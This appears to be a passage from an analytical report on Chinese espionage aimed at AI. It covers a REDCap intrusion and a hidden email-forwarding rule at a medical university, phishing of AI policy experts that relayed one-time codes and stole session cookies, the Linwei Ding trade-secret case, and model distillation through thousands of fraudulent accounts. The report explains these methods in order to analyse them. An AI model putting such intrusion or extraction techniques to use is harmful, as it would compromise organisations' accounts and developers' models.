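The value of *d* also depends on who has the weights. If a Chinese company sold access to a stolen American model, thousands of users could compare its answers with the original's, though a distilled model might also give similar answers. An intelligence agency could run the same model on its own computers for years without outsiders seeing its output.

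## Universities, medical centres and AI policy experts as targets

AI companies hire many of their researchers from universities, and some professors work for both a company and a university. Universities also do research for the armed forces, and their medical schools run trials for drug companies. A hacker who cannot get into a leading AI laboratory might still learn something useful from the academics who work with it.

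Universities are also relatively easy to break into. Students, visitors and outside collaborators need access to the network, often from their own computers, and research groups sometimes set up servers without involving the central IT department. One compromised server can give hackers a way into a whole campus network, according to *A hidden hand in the research lab* (2026), a warning from UT Austin RSOC, a security office that serves Texas universities and state agencies.

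It is less obvious what spies would gain from hacking universities, because academics publish most of their AI research, often with the code, and it is usually free to download. Few universities can afford to train models as large as those of the leading companies, so they are unlikely to hold very valuable model weights. Most of what they keep private is unfinished work, such as drafts, failed experiments and grant applications that describe projects years before the results appear. Stealing it might give a rival laboratory a head start of several months. Medical schools also have patient records, which they cannot publish and which could help to train medical AI. Some defence contracts also forbid researchers to publish their work.

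Email may be worth more than any of this, because academics write to companies, ministries and military commands that are harder to hack.

Chinese hackers have targeted universities. QTFY took data from some, and prosecutors allege that the MSS's Shanghai bureau wanted access to the mailboxes of COVID-19 researchers. But a university works on hundreds of subjects, so a breach alone is poor evidence of an interest in AI.

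### The intrusion at a medical research university

In June 2026 Google published an unusually detailed account of what a China-linked group it calls UNC6508 was looking for. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes the group's campaign against hospitals, academic medical centres, military health institutions, professional bodies and health regulators in North America. Google notified the victims it found in the United States and Canada but did not name them publicly. It gives the most detail about one medical research university.

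The hackers got into the university in September 2023 through a server running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build surveys and databases. Google could not confirm how they broke into the server. CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected* notes that REDCap received fixes for several critical flaws during 2023. REDCap lets administrators keep old versions running beside the current one, and Google saw the hackers looking for vulnerable old versions at several organisations.

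Three months later the hackers installed malware that recorded the username and password of anyone who logged in to REDCap. It hid the passwords in REDCap's database. Whenever the university upgraded REDCap, the malware copied itself into the new version.

The hackers collected passwords this way for more than a year. Some of the login details also worked elsewhere on the university's systems, and the hackers used them to get into an administrator's account, which let them change other people's email settings.

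Many organisations use automatic rules to check email for particular words, for example to stop staff from sending out confidential data. The hackers created such a rule to search incoming and outgoing messages for words and addresses on a list. The system sent a hidden copy of any matching message to a Gmail account the hackers controlled. The sender and the recipient saw nothing unusual, and the hackers did not need to put malware on anyone's computer. Google had not seen China-linked hackers use this method before.

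The rule also exposed people outside the university. If an engineer at a defence company wrote to a professor at the university, the hackers could receive the message without breaking into the company.

Google discovered the campaign in late 2025. The activity at the university continued until that November, about 26 months after the first break-in. Google then disabled the Gmail account. Patrick Whitsell, who co-wrote the report, told CyberScoop that the known victims were probably a fraction of the total and that several suspected intrusions were still under investigation.

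Such access could also endanger patients. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of an American organisation that helps health companies share information about threats, told Cybersecurity Dive that hackers could later use the same routes for disruption or extortion. Google found no sign that UNC6508 had any aim other than espionage.

### What the search terms show

Investigators usually have to infer what hackers want from whom they attack. UNC6508's email rule is more direct evidence, because the hackers had to specify which messages they wanted. They entered nearly 150 keywords and other search terms, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*. Several were misspelled, which led Google to think somebody maintained the list by hand.

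Besides the subjects in Google's report, SecurityWeek mentions naval assets, military command units and diplomatic bodies. Luke McNamara, deputy chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, described some of the defence terms in comments that appear in SOFX's *China-Linked Spies Stole Data from Medical, Military Research Networks Across North America* (2026). Together these accounts give the following picture:

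| Subject | What the hackers looked for |
|---|---|
| Defence industry | Any email to or from certain large companies, and the addresses of individuals at smaller ones |
| Military strategy | Indo-Pacific operations, command units and naval assets |
| Government | Diplomatic and other government bodies |
| Advanced technology | AI, drones and other uncrewed vehicles |
| Hacking | Offensive cyber programmes and research |
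| Medicine | Medical research facilities and the disease chikungunya |

McNamara said defence-related terms made up "a significant bulk" of the list, although the full title of Google's report mentions AI first, before cyber, medical and defence research.

That does not necessarily mean the hackers cared less about AI. Searching for the defence industry takes many terms, because each company has its own name and email address, while one or two phrases would find most messages about AI. If the list had 60 defence company addresses that each matched one message a week, and the single phrase "artificial intelligence" matched 200, the hackers would receive more than three times as many messages about AI as about defence. Many of those would be newsletters and seminar invitations, so the number of messages is not a good measure of priority either.

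It is also unclear what sort of AI the hackers wanted to learn about. Whitsell told Cybersecurity Dive that their aims included American defence strategy and advanced technology "such as autonomous defense and uncrewed vehicle systems". They may therefore have been more interested in how the US armed forces use AI than in how companies train models.

A medical university is an odd place to look for most of these subjects. The hackers may have used the same list of search terms at every organisation they entered, and Google thought the breadth of the terms might point to targets outside medicine. A list used everywhere would be better evidence of the group's collection priorities than one written for a single victim. But the group may also have known that this university worked with the military, since its other targets included military health institutions.

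Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease, stands out from the rest of the list. An outbreak began in the Chinese province of Guangdong in July 2025. If the group added the term after that, it was responding to the news within four months, much as the Shanghai bureau allegedly did with COVID-19. Google noted that the term's appearance coincided with the outbreak but did not say when the group added it.

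Little on the list concerns manufacturing, also. Drones, AI and medicine appear in China's industrial plans, but Indo-Pacific operations and diplomatic bodies do not, and a military or foreign-policy customer could have wanted almost everything on the list. The list does not show that interest in AI was growing, because there is no earlier one from the same group to compare it with.

The search terms also do not show which messages the hackers received. UT Austin RSOC writes that the stolen material "spanned medical research, defense topics and infectious-disease data", but Google's report lists these as subjects the hackers searched for and does not describe any stolen message. UNC6508 could have obtained valuable AI research, or only a large number of conference announcements. Google's report also does not identify an AI company or a specialised AI laboratory among the victims.

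The attribution to China also deserves some caution. Google has "high confidence" that UNC6508 carried out the activity, because the same malware and infrastructure appeared in several intrusions. Its public case for linking the group to China relies partly on the match between the group's priorities and the Chinese state's, so using the group's search terms to show what China wants would be partly circular. Google probably has technical evidence that it has not published, and McNamara told Reuters that the group's methods also resembled those of earlier Chinese hackers. But nobody has publicly connected UNC6508 to a particular agency or contractor, and it does not overlap with any other publicly known group.

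### The impersonation of AI experts

Chinese hackers have also targeted policy experts, who have even less AI technology to steal than universities do. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes phishing by a China-linked group that the company calls TA419. Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026) reports that since at least April 2025 the group had been trying to steal passwords from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan. Nobody had publicly reported on the group before. Greig adds that it registered web addresses resembling those of organisations including the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, and the office of Japan's defence minister.

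In February 2026 the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank to ask for feedback on the military use of Claude, according to *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* (Woollacott, 2026). The email is not evidence of a break-in at Anthropic, because the hackers only impersonated the employee.

The main campaign began on 8 July. TA419 sent emails posing first as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science policy office, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. Some messages invited the recipient to join a fictitious "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for help with a Senate report on AI export controls, which was also fictitious.

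The first email was harmless, which made it hard for a security filter to detect. The hackers sent a link only to people who replied. It led through several addresses to a page that looked like Microsoft's file-sharing service OneDrive, with a false login window. When someone typed a password, the page passed it to the real Microsoft site, which required a one-time code as usual. The page passed the code on as well, and copied the session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in. With the cookie, the hackers could open the account without entering the password or another code. Their software also ticked "Keep me signed in" so the cookie would work for longer.

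Proofpoint saw fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, and described the targets as experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters report, names Alex Engler as one of them. Engler is a former White House official who now runs a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He thought the message sent in Parker's name seemed slightly wrong, and realised it was fake after checking with other people in the field. Parker knew of two people who had received such messages. None of the press accounts reports that a target gave up a password.

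The choice of recipients is better evidence of what the hackers wanted than the contents of the emails, as it was in the phishing of OpenAI's staff. The hackers wrote to fewer than ten people, all of whom worked on AI policy, and probably chose them because of that work. Proofpoint concluded that the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone".

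Proofpoint attributed the activity to China based on the hackers' tools, their infrastructure and the match between their targets and Chinese intelligence priorities. The third reason is circular, as in the UNC6508 case, but the first two do not depend on it.

### Intelligence on AI policy and theft of AI technology

An export-control expert's mailbox may contain drafts of a new rule, notes from a meeting with officials, or a frank opinion about which restrictions the government could enforce. A Chinese official could use this information to prepare for negotiations or find gaps in a planned chip ban. A company that learned of the ban three months early could buy the chips before it took effect.

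Intelligence about policy can therefore have commercial value even if nobody steals any technology. But collecting it is different from copying a rival's product. Governments have always tried to learn one another's plans, and the promise Xi and Obama exchanged in 2015 did not forbid this. An American agency would presumably like to read the email of China's AI advisers for the same reasons.

TA419's activity is weak evidence that hacking follows China's industrial plans. Those plans list technologies that China wants to make, while TA419 seems to have wanted to know what the United States would do about them. Proofpoint sees the AI emails as an extension of the group's earlier interest in defence, national security, energy and foreign policy. By 2026 AI had become a large part of foreign policy, with disputes over chip exports and the distillation of American models, so a group that followed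 foreign policy would have taken an interest in it without being told to steal AI.

A similar campaign took place in 2025, during a trade dispute between the US and China. According to The Hacker News (2025), a group that Proofpoint calls TA415 targeted the US government, think tanks and academics in July and August. It posed as John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on competition with China, and as the US-China Business Council. Most of the targets worked on trade, economic policy or relations between the two countries.

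According to SecurityWeek, TA415 operates as a private contractor called Chengdu 404, which has ties to i-Soon. US prosecutors charged three Chengdu 404 employees in 2020 over hacking by APT41, whose victims included high-technology companies. So a contractor with a history of attacking technology companies turned to economic policy when that became urgent, which is the opposite of the claimed shift toward technology. Proofpoint called the change a "pivot" and thought the timing noteworthy. However, one summer's emails do not show that the company stopped stealing technology, and a contractor can do both kinds of work for different customers.

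Hackers have also targeted policy experts outside the United States. Greig reports that Cisco Talos discovered the large campaign against Asian governments while investigating phishing aimed at Taiwan's academics, think tanks and civil society groups in March 2026. The hackers used news about the Trump administration and imitations of real events as bait. Taiwan's policy experts would interest Chinese intelligence even if the island had no chip industry.

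TA419's activity and the phishing of OpenAI's staff should be counted separately, because an analyst who grouped them as AI incidents might conclude that Chinese hackers are increasingly after AI technology. The number of people working on AI policy has also grown quickly, so hackers who chose policy experts at random would now reach more AI specialists than ten years ago.

Some targets have information about both policy and technology. A law firm may advise one client on export rules and hold another's unpublished patent applications. An academic who advises the government may also test unreleased models for a company. Proofpoint's phrase "rather than technology theft alone" allows for both aims, and investigators would need to know which messages the hackers opened to tell the two apart.

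### Research security and its costs

Much of the advice to universities after the UNC6508 campaign concerns ordinary maintenance. In June 2026, UT Austin RSOC told institutions to find every REDCap server on their networks, including those that research groups had set up themselves, and to make sure none ran an outdated version. It also recommended checking email-forwarding rules regularly and keeping logs that go back far enough to reveal a long intrusion. Google told administrators to remove old versions of REDCap completely and to use different passwords for different systems.

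Both also recommended login methods that resist phishing. Proofpoint suggested one such method, the passkey, after the TA419 campaign. A passkey is a secret stored on a person's device that works only with the real website, so a fake OneDrive page cannot pass it on. Passkeys would have blocked TA419's technique and, on an administrator's account, made UNC6508's stolen passwords much less useful.

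Other rules concern whom academics work with. From the 2026 fiscal year (which began in October 2025), the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with any organisation on its "1286 list". The list names foreign institutions and recruitment programmes that the department considers a threat to national security. The ban covers grants and contracts to universities, and the use of a listed organisation's equipment. The department warns that working with someone affiliated with a listed organisation is also a compliance risk.

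Scientists normally publish the results of fundamental research, so the rule restricts cooperation on work that China could read about later anyway. One argument for the rule is that collaborators see results before publication and learn methods that never appear in a paper. The department also may not want to help a laboratory that works for the PLA. But the rule would not have stopped UNC6508, which needed a weak server and a reused password, or TA419, which pretended to be American experts.

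Investigators' focus on academics' connections with China has already led to failed prosecutions in the United States. Under its China Initiative, the Justice Department charged professors with hiding such connections from the agencies that funded them. They included Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors accused neither man of stealing research. Hu went to trial on fraud and false-statement charges in 2021. The jury could not agree, and the judge then acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Chen in January 2022, a year after his arrest.

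For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Many also said they would avoid applying for federal grants. Using the addresses on published papers, the researchers found a steady increase in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States back to China.

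The survey probably overstates the fear somewhat. An advocacy group for Asian American academics helped run it, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. It also took place just as the China Initiative was ending, so it cannot show how scientists feel in 2026. The moves to China may have had other causes, including the pandemic and generous offers from Chinese universities. But even if the survey overstated the share who felt unsafe by 20 percentage points, the true figure would still be about half, and the collapsed prosecutions gave scientists a reason to feel that way.

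These harms matter particularly in AI. MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied China, looked at researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. If suspicion leads some of them to move to China, laboratories there gain experienced staff, who can also bring tacit knowledge that UNC6508 could not have copied from a mailbox.

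## AI know-how taken by employees and through distillation

Engineers who move to another country take what they have learned with them, usually legally. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, also took more than a thousand of the company's documents. The FBI called his January 2026 conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, but a judge later overturned the economic espionage part. His trial produced better public evidence of what was stolen than any known hack of an AI company has.

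American officials also accuse six Chinese companies of obtaining AI know-how through distillation, by asking American models millions of questions and training their own models on the answers. Neither distillation nor taking know-how as an employee required breaking into a company's network.

These cases may be the best documented partly because evidence of them was the easiest to collect. Ding was in the United States, where the police could arrest him, and AI companies can keep records of what their customers ask. A hacker working for the MSS from China would leave less evidence.

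### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. For about a year, starting in spring 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

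The jury found that the files contained trade secrets about most parts of an AI supercomputer. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the chips that Google designs for AI, its systems of graphics processors, the network cards that connect the machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The list does not include model weights, so a company with these files could have learned how Google builds the machines that train its models but would not have obtained the models themselves.

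Published figures for the size of the theft vary widely. Prosecutors first alleged more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The government's total eventually reached 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. But the government considered only 105 of the documents confidential, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. Counting all the documents instead of only the confidential ones makes the theft look about 12 times larger.

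Around June 2022, soon after he began copying, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, Rongshu. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could copy Google's technology, adapt it and turn it into an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned from Google within two weeks.

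Ding started taking the files about five months before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so the restrictions did not prompt the theft. But they may have made the files more valuable, because a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips had more reason to learn how to combine large numbers of weaker ones.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

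On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of stolen secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled.

Prosecutors had some evidence of this. Ding's presentations to investors mentioned China's policies promoting AI. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai, which encourages people with valuable skills to come to China, and wrote that he would help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to the international level. According to the Justice Department, he also intended to help two state-controlled entities by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

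Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that nothing showed Ding had meant to use the documents for his startup or the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Fondo said Ding had apparently spent months intending to do things he never did.

The judge, Vince Chhabria, was more concerned about the dates. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, when Ding uploaded the files. Their evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards, at least four months after the last upload. After the trial, they argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same crime, which would have put the theft and the intent in the same period. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo told him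 that prosecutors could have solved the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China was affiliated with the government. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only that, by late 2023, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

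The finding about Ding's colleagues is more informative about Chinese espionage than the part of the ruling about dates, which concerns how prosecutors built their case. After an investigation with Google's cooperation and an 11-day trial, the government had no evidence that a Chinese official had asked for the files.

But Ding's use of China's AI policies fits one version of the industrial-plan view. He seems to have treated them as a hacking contractor might, as a guide to what investors and the state would pay for.

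On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

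The US government also acted outside the courts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a startup programme called MiraclePlus that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The accusation did not require MiraclePlus to be an arm of the state, and taking a stake in a startup does not make an investor one. China's commerce ministry opposed the sanctions and said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

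Ding's acquittal was one of several setbacks for American prosecutors. They had failed to convict the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in 2024, and in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company. The case was dismissed "with prejudice", so the department cannot bring the same charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Pangang's state ownership made a link to the government much easier to show than in Ding's case, so the three cases did not all fail for the same reason. Prosecutors did convict Xu Yanjun, who was an intelligence officer.

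### Have insiders replaced hackers?

In November 2025, two months before the Ding verdict, ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* argued that insiders had become central to Chinese economic espionage. It describes employees who leave with a company's secrets, employees who stay and keep passing them on, and employees who give other people access.

ITIF's examples of hacking and insider theft cover much the same years, so they do not show that one method replaced the other. Its early hacking cases, Operation Aurora and Night Dragon, date from 2008 to 2010. Its insider cases go back just as far, to an engineer who joined Avago, an American maker of wireless components, in 2006. Its later examples include hacking between 2011 and 2018 and insider thefts in 2014 and 2017. According to ITIF, China began trying to bring scientists home from the United States in 1949, so its recruitment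 of people with foreign knowledge is older than hacking.

Prosecutions would be a poor measure of the balance between insider theft and hacking in any case, because insiders usually work in the country whose companies they steal from, while most of the accused hackers are in China. Suppose 50 insiders and 50 hackers steal from American companies in a year, and prosecutors can bring ten of the insiders to trial but only one of the hackers. Judging by the trials, insiders would seem to have done ten times as much of the stealing, although the two groups were the same size. The longer list from CSIS depends less on trials, but its combined percentages do not show whether hacking's share has fallen.

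Theft by employees and hacking can also overlap. Prosecutors allege that a product manager at Safran's Suzhou office planted malware for hackers who worked with the MSS. The case fits both categories, and how analysts classify such cases could create an apparent trend.

ITIF is more convincing on what motivates insiders. China launched its Thousand Talents Program in 2008 to attract scientists, and by 2019 about 600 of its recruits worked for American companies, according to a New York Times report that ITIF cites. To support Yu Long's application, the programme asked for documents from Long's job at the research centre of the engine maker United Technologies. Police arrested Long in November 2014 after Long tried to fly to China with papers on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters, and Long pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets.

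In another case, Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, planned to sell a coating for food packaging that had cost its developers about $120 million. A Chinese company promised to help her win talent awards, and the partners received millions of dollars in government grants. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021. State money was part of her scheme from an early stage, whereas Ding applied to a talent plan only after copying the files.

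These programmes give people a reason to take technology without an intelligence officer having to choose the target. This helps to explain why investigators often find thefts that suit Chinese policy but find no order to commit them. It also means that the thefts can include technology of little strategic importance, such as a coating for drinks cans.

For AI, the evidence for ITIF's argument is mostly the Ding case. Ding, an engineer, used a notes application to take more from Google's AI programme than Chinese hackers are publicly known to have taken from any AI developer. His case shows that insiders can succeed, but one case is not enough to show that they are now the main threat.

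### How distillation works

Suppose a developer has a weak model that makes arithmetic mistakes. When the developer asks it what a shirt cost before a 20% discount if it now costs $40, the model adds 20% and gets $48. The developer asks a stronger model the same question, whose output shows that $40 is 80% of the original price and divides 40 by 0.8 to get $50. The developer then adds the question and the whole explanation to the weak model's training data.

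Training then changes the weak model's weights to make it more likely to write the same explanation. Its error on each word is usually measured as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word the stronger model used. If it gave the word "divides" a probability of 10%, the error is 2.3, and if training raises that probability to 80%, the error falls to 0.2. A single example makes little difference, but after many thousands of varied ones the weak model can solve problems that neither model has seen.

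The weak model learns more from the explanation than from the answer alone. This is one reason companies often hide part of their models' reasoning, and why a competitor would want to recover it.

Someone who distils a stronger model never sees its weights or training code, and the copy is imperfect. But distillation is much cheaper than discovering good answers from scratch. AI companies regularly distil their own models to make smaller versions for customers, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). They object when a competitor distils their models without permission.

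### The accusations of 2026

In that post, published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so many of the accounts may not have looked unusual on their own.

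MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to VentureBeat. That leaves roughly 3 million for Moonshot and DeepSeek together, although DeepSeek is the best known of the three.

Anthropic said it named these companies because data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and because it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. This evidence is more direct than the evidence behind many hacking attributions. But only Anthropic has the records, and it competes with the companies it accused.

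The White House took up the accusation two months later. In a memo published on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of its science policy office, wrote that coordinated campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He added that foreign developers could then release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

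The memo's figure is close to Anthropic's 24,000, so the White House may have relied partly on the same evidence. If so, the memo is not independent confirmation. President Trump was also about to visit Beijing to seek economic concessions, which gave the administration a reason to publicise a complaint against China.

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency responsible for protecting American civilian networks. The agencies alleged that six companies had extracted "billions of tokens", the words and parts of words that language models process, in millions of requests since at least late 2024.

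| Company | Alleged period | American models | Purpose or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 models from the same four families | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Improving its Qwen models, including at software engineering |
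| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Improving M2's reasoning and programming |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT models | Improving Step 4's programming and ability to act as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens |

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many accounts and intermediaries so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. Some intermediaries also hid which country the requests came from.

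Some entries in the lists of models are hard to reconcile with release dates. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, and at least eight of the 12 American models on its list came out later. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that the company released afterward. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly distilled it.

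Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and use, so training on its output is much harder to describe as theft. One model appears on the list twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. That may have broken Anthropic's rules on who can use its products, but it is not distillation.

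These problems do not refute the main accusation, particularly against the four companies that Anthropic had also named. Besides the three it accused in February, Anthropic had said Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). But the problems make the details of the accusation less trustworthy than their precision suggests, and outsiders cannot check those details against the underlying records.

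### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the official scale that American intelligence analysts use, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies were following that scale, they thought there was a 20% to 45% chance that the government did not know.

Saying that the Chinese government knew about distillation by Chinese companies is a weak accusation, because by the spring of 2026 any official who read the news knew that American companies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it. Chinese law also requires companies with more than three Communist Party members to have a party cell, and ITIF says these cells take part in appointments and management decisions. An official could learn from a party cell that a company was training on American models without learning that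 it used false accounts.

None of this shows that Beijing ordered the distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by Beijing. Even tacit encouragement is a stronger claim than awareness, since a government that knows about a practice may only tolerate it or have no interest in it. The Next Web notes that the advisory is very specific about technique but notably cautious about the state's role.

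American agencies did not connect any of the six AI companies with an intelligence service or allege that the companies broke into an American developer's network. The agencies make stronger claims when they think they have the evidence. Two weeks earlier, the FBI and the NSA had linked the company behind the QTFY hacking group to two units of the MSS. Analysts who count Chinese hacking should therefore leave out the six companies' campaigns.

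The presidents' 2015 promise probably does not cover them either, because a government can know about something without "knowingly" supporting it, and it is unclear whether distillation counts as either hacking or theft.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Anthropic's most specific complaint was that the accounts violated its terms of service and its restrictions on where people can use Claude. This makes distillation a breach of contract, the least disputed description of it. But contracts are little help against a company in China that used false names, and closing the accounts, the usual remedy, works only until the company opens new ones.

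The US government uses stronger language, and American law gives it some support. The law protects trade secrets from anyone who acquires them by "improper means", which include misrepresentation. Opening thousands of accounts under false identities could qualify. But the law explicitly allows reverse engineering, and questioning a model to work out how it behaves looks a lot like that. A court would also have to decide whether a secret was involved, since the companies sell their models' answers to millions of people. Hidden reasoning that a company never meant to sell would be the easiest to call a secret. Copyright offers even less protection, because US copyright covers only works with a human author.

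Economic espionage would be even harder to prove, because prosecutors would also have to show the kind of link to the Chinese state that they could not prove in Ding's case. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that a commercial recipient in China is not the same as the Chinese government.

Critics also see a double standard when American AI companies defend training on other people's books as legitimate but call training on their own models' answers theft. Writers, artists and media organisations are suing American AI companies, alleging that the companies trained models on their work without permission. Fortune (2026) describes how hard it is to draw the line between theft and standard industry practice.

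The comparison is imperfect, because using thousands of false accounts to get around a ban is more deceptive than downloading a public web page. But it shows that much of the objection is to the deception rather than the learning. If a Chinese company had openly bought access from a seller that allowed this use, it would be hard to call the result anything but competition.

China's government rejects the accusation. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called it a deliberate attack on AI development in China, according to The Next Web. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

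The agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. The Next Web objects that innocent users would get worse answers without knowing it. If a company has a million accounts and one in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, a detection system that catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of other customers would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers. A better system would flag fewer innocent customers, but this is hard because distillers are so rare.

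### How much distillation helped Chinese developers

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. But scale measures how much data the companies collected, not how much their models improved, and a company could spend heavily on data that proved only moderately useful.

Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens of text, so a few billion tokens obtained through distillation can supply only a tiny share of what a Chinese model learns. They are valuable in the later stages of training, where a modest number of good examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning or programming. Anthropic's Klein told Fox News that distillation targets these stages. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said that Anthropic could not quantify them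 precisely.

The agencies make a stronger point about costs. When R1 came out, many people cited a training cost of about $6 million as evidence that DeepSeek had found a far more efficient way to build models. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. It was also misleading because it came from DeepSeek's report on V3, an earlier model, and covered only the main training run, not the research and failed experiments before it.

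Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. This claim is more defensible than the agencies' because it allows for both engineering and distillation. A company that distills still needs its own chips, a capable model to start from and engineers who know which examples to collect, so distillation most helps companies that could already build a good model without it. A company that relied on it completely would also struggle to overtake the model it was copying.

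A developer could settle the question by training two copies of the same model with the same computing power, one on the developer's own data and the other on that data plus distilled data. If the model scored 40 on a programming test before this training, and the copies then scored 62 without distilled data and 70 with it, distillation would account for 8 of the 30 points that the better copy gained. The Chinese companies could run this experiment but have little reason to publish the result, and American companies do not know exactly which data their competitors used.
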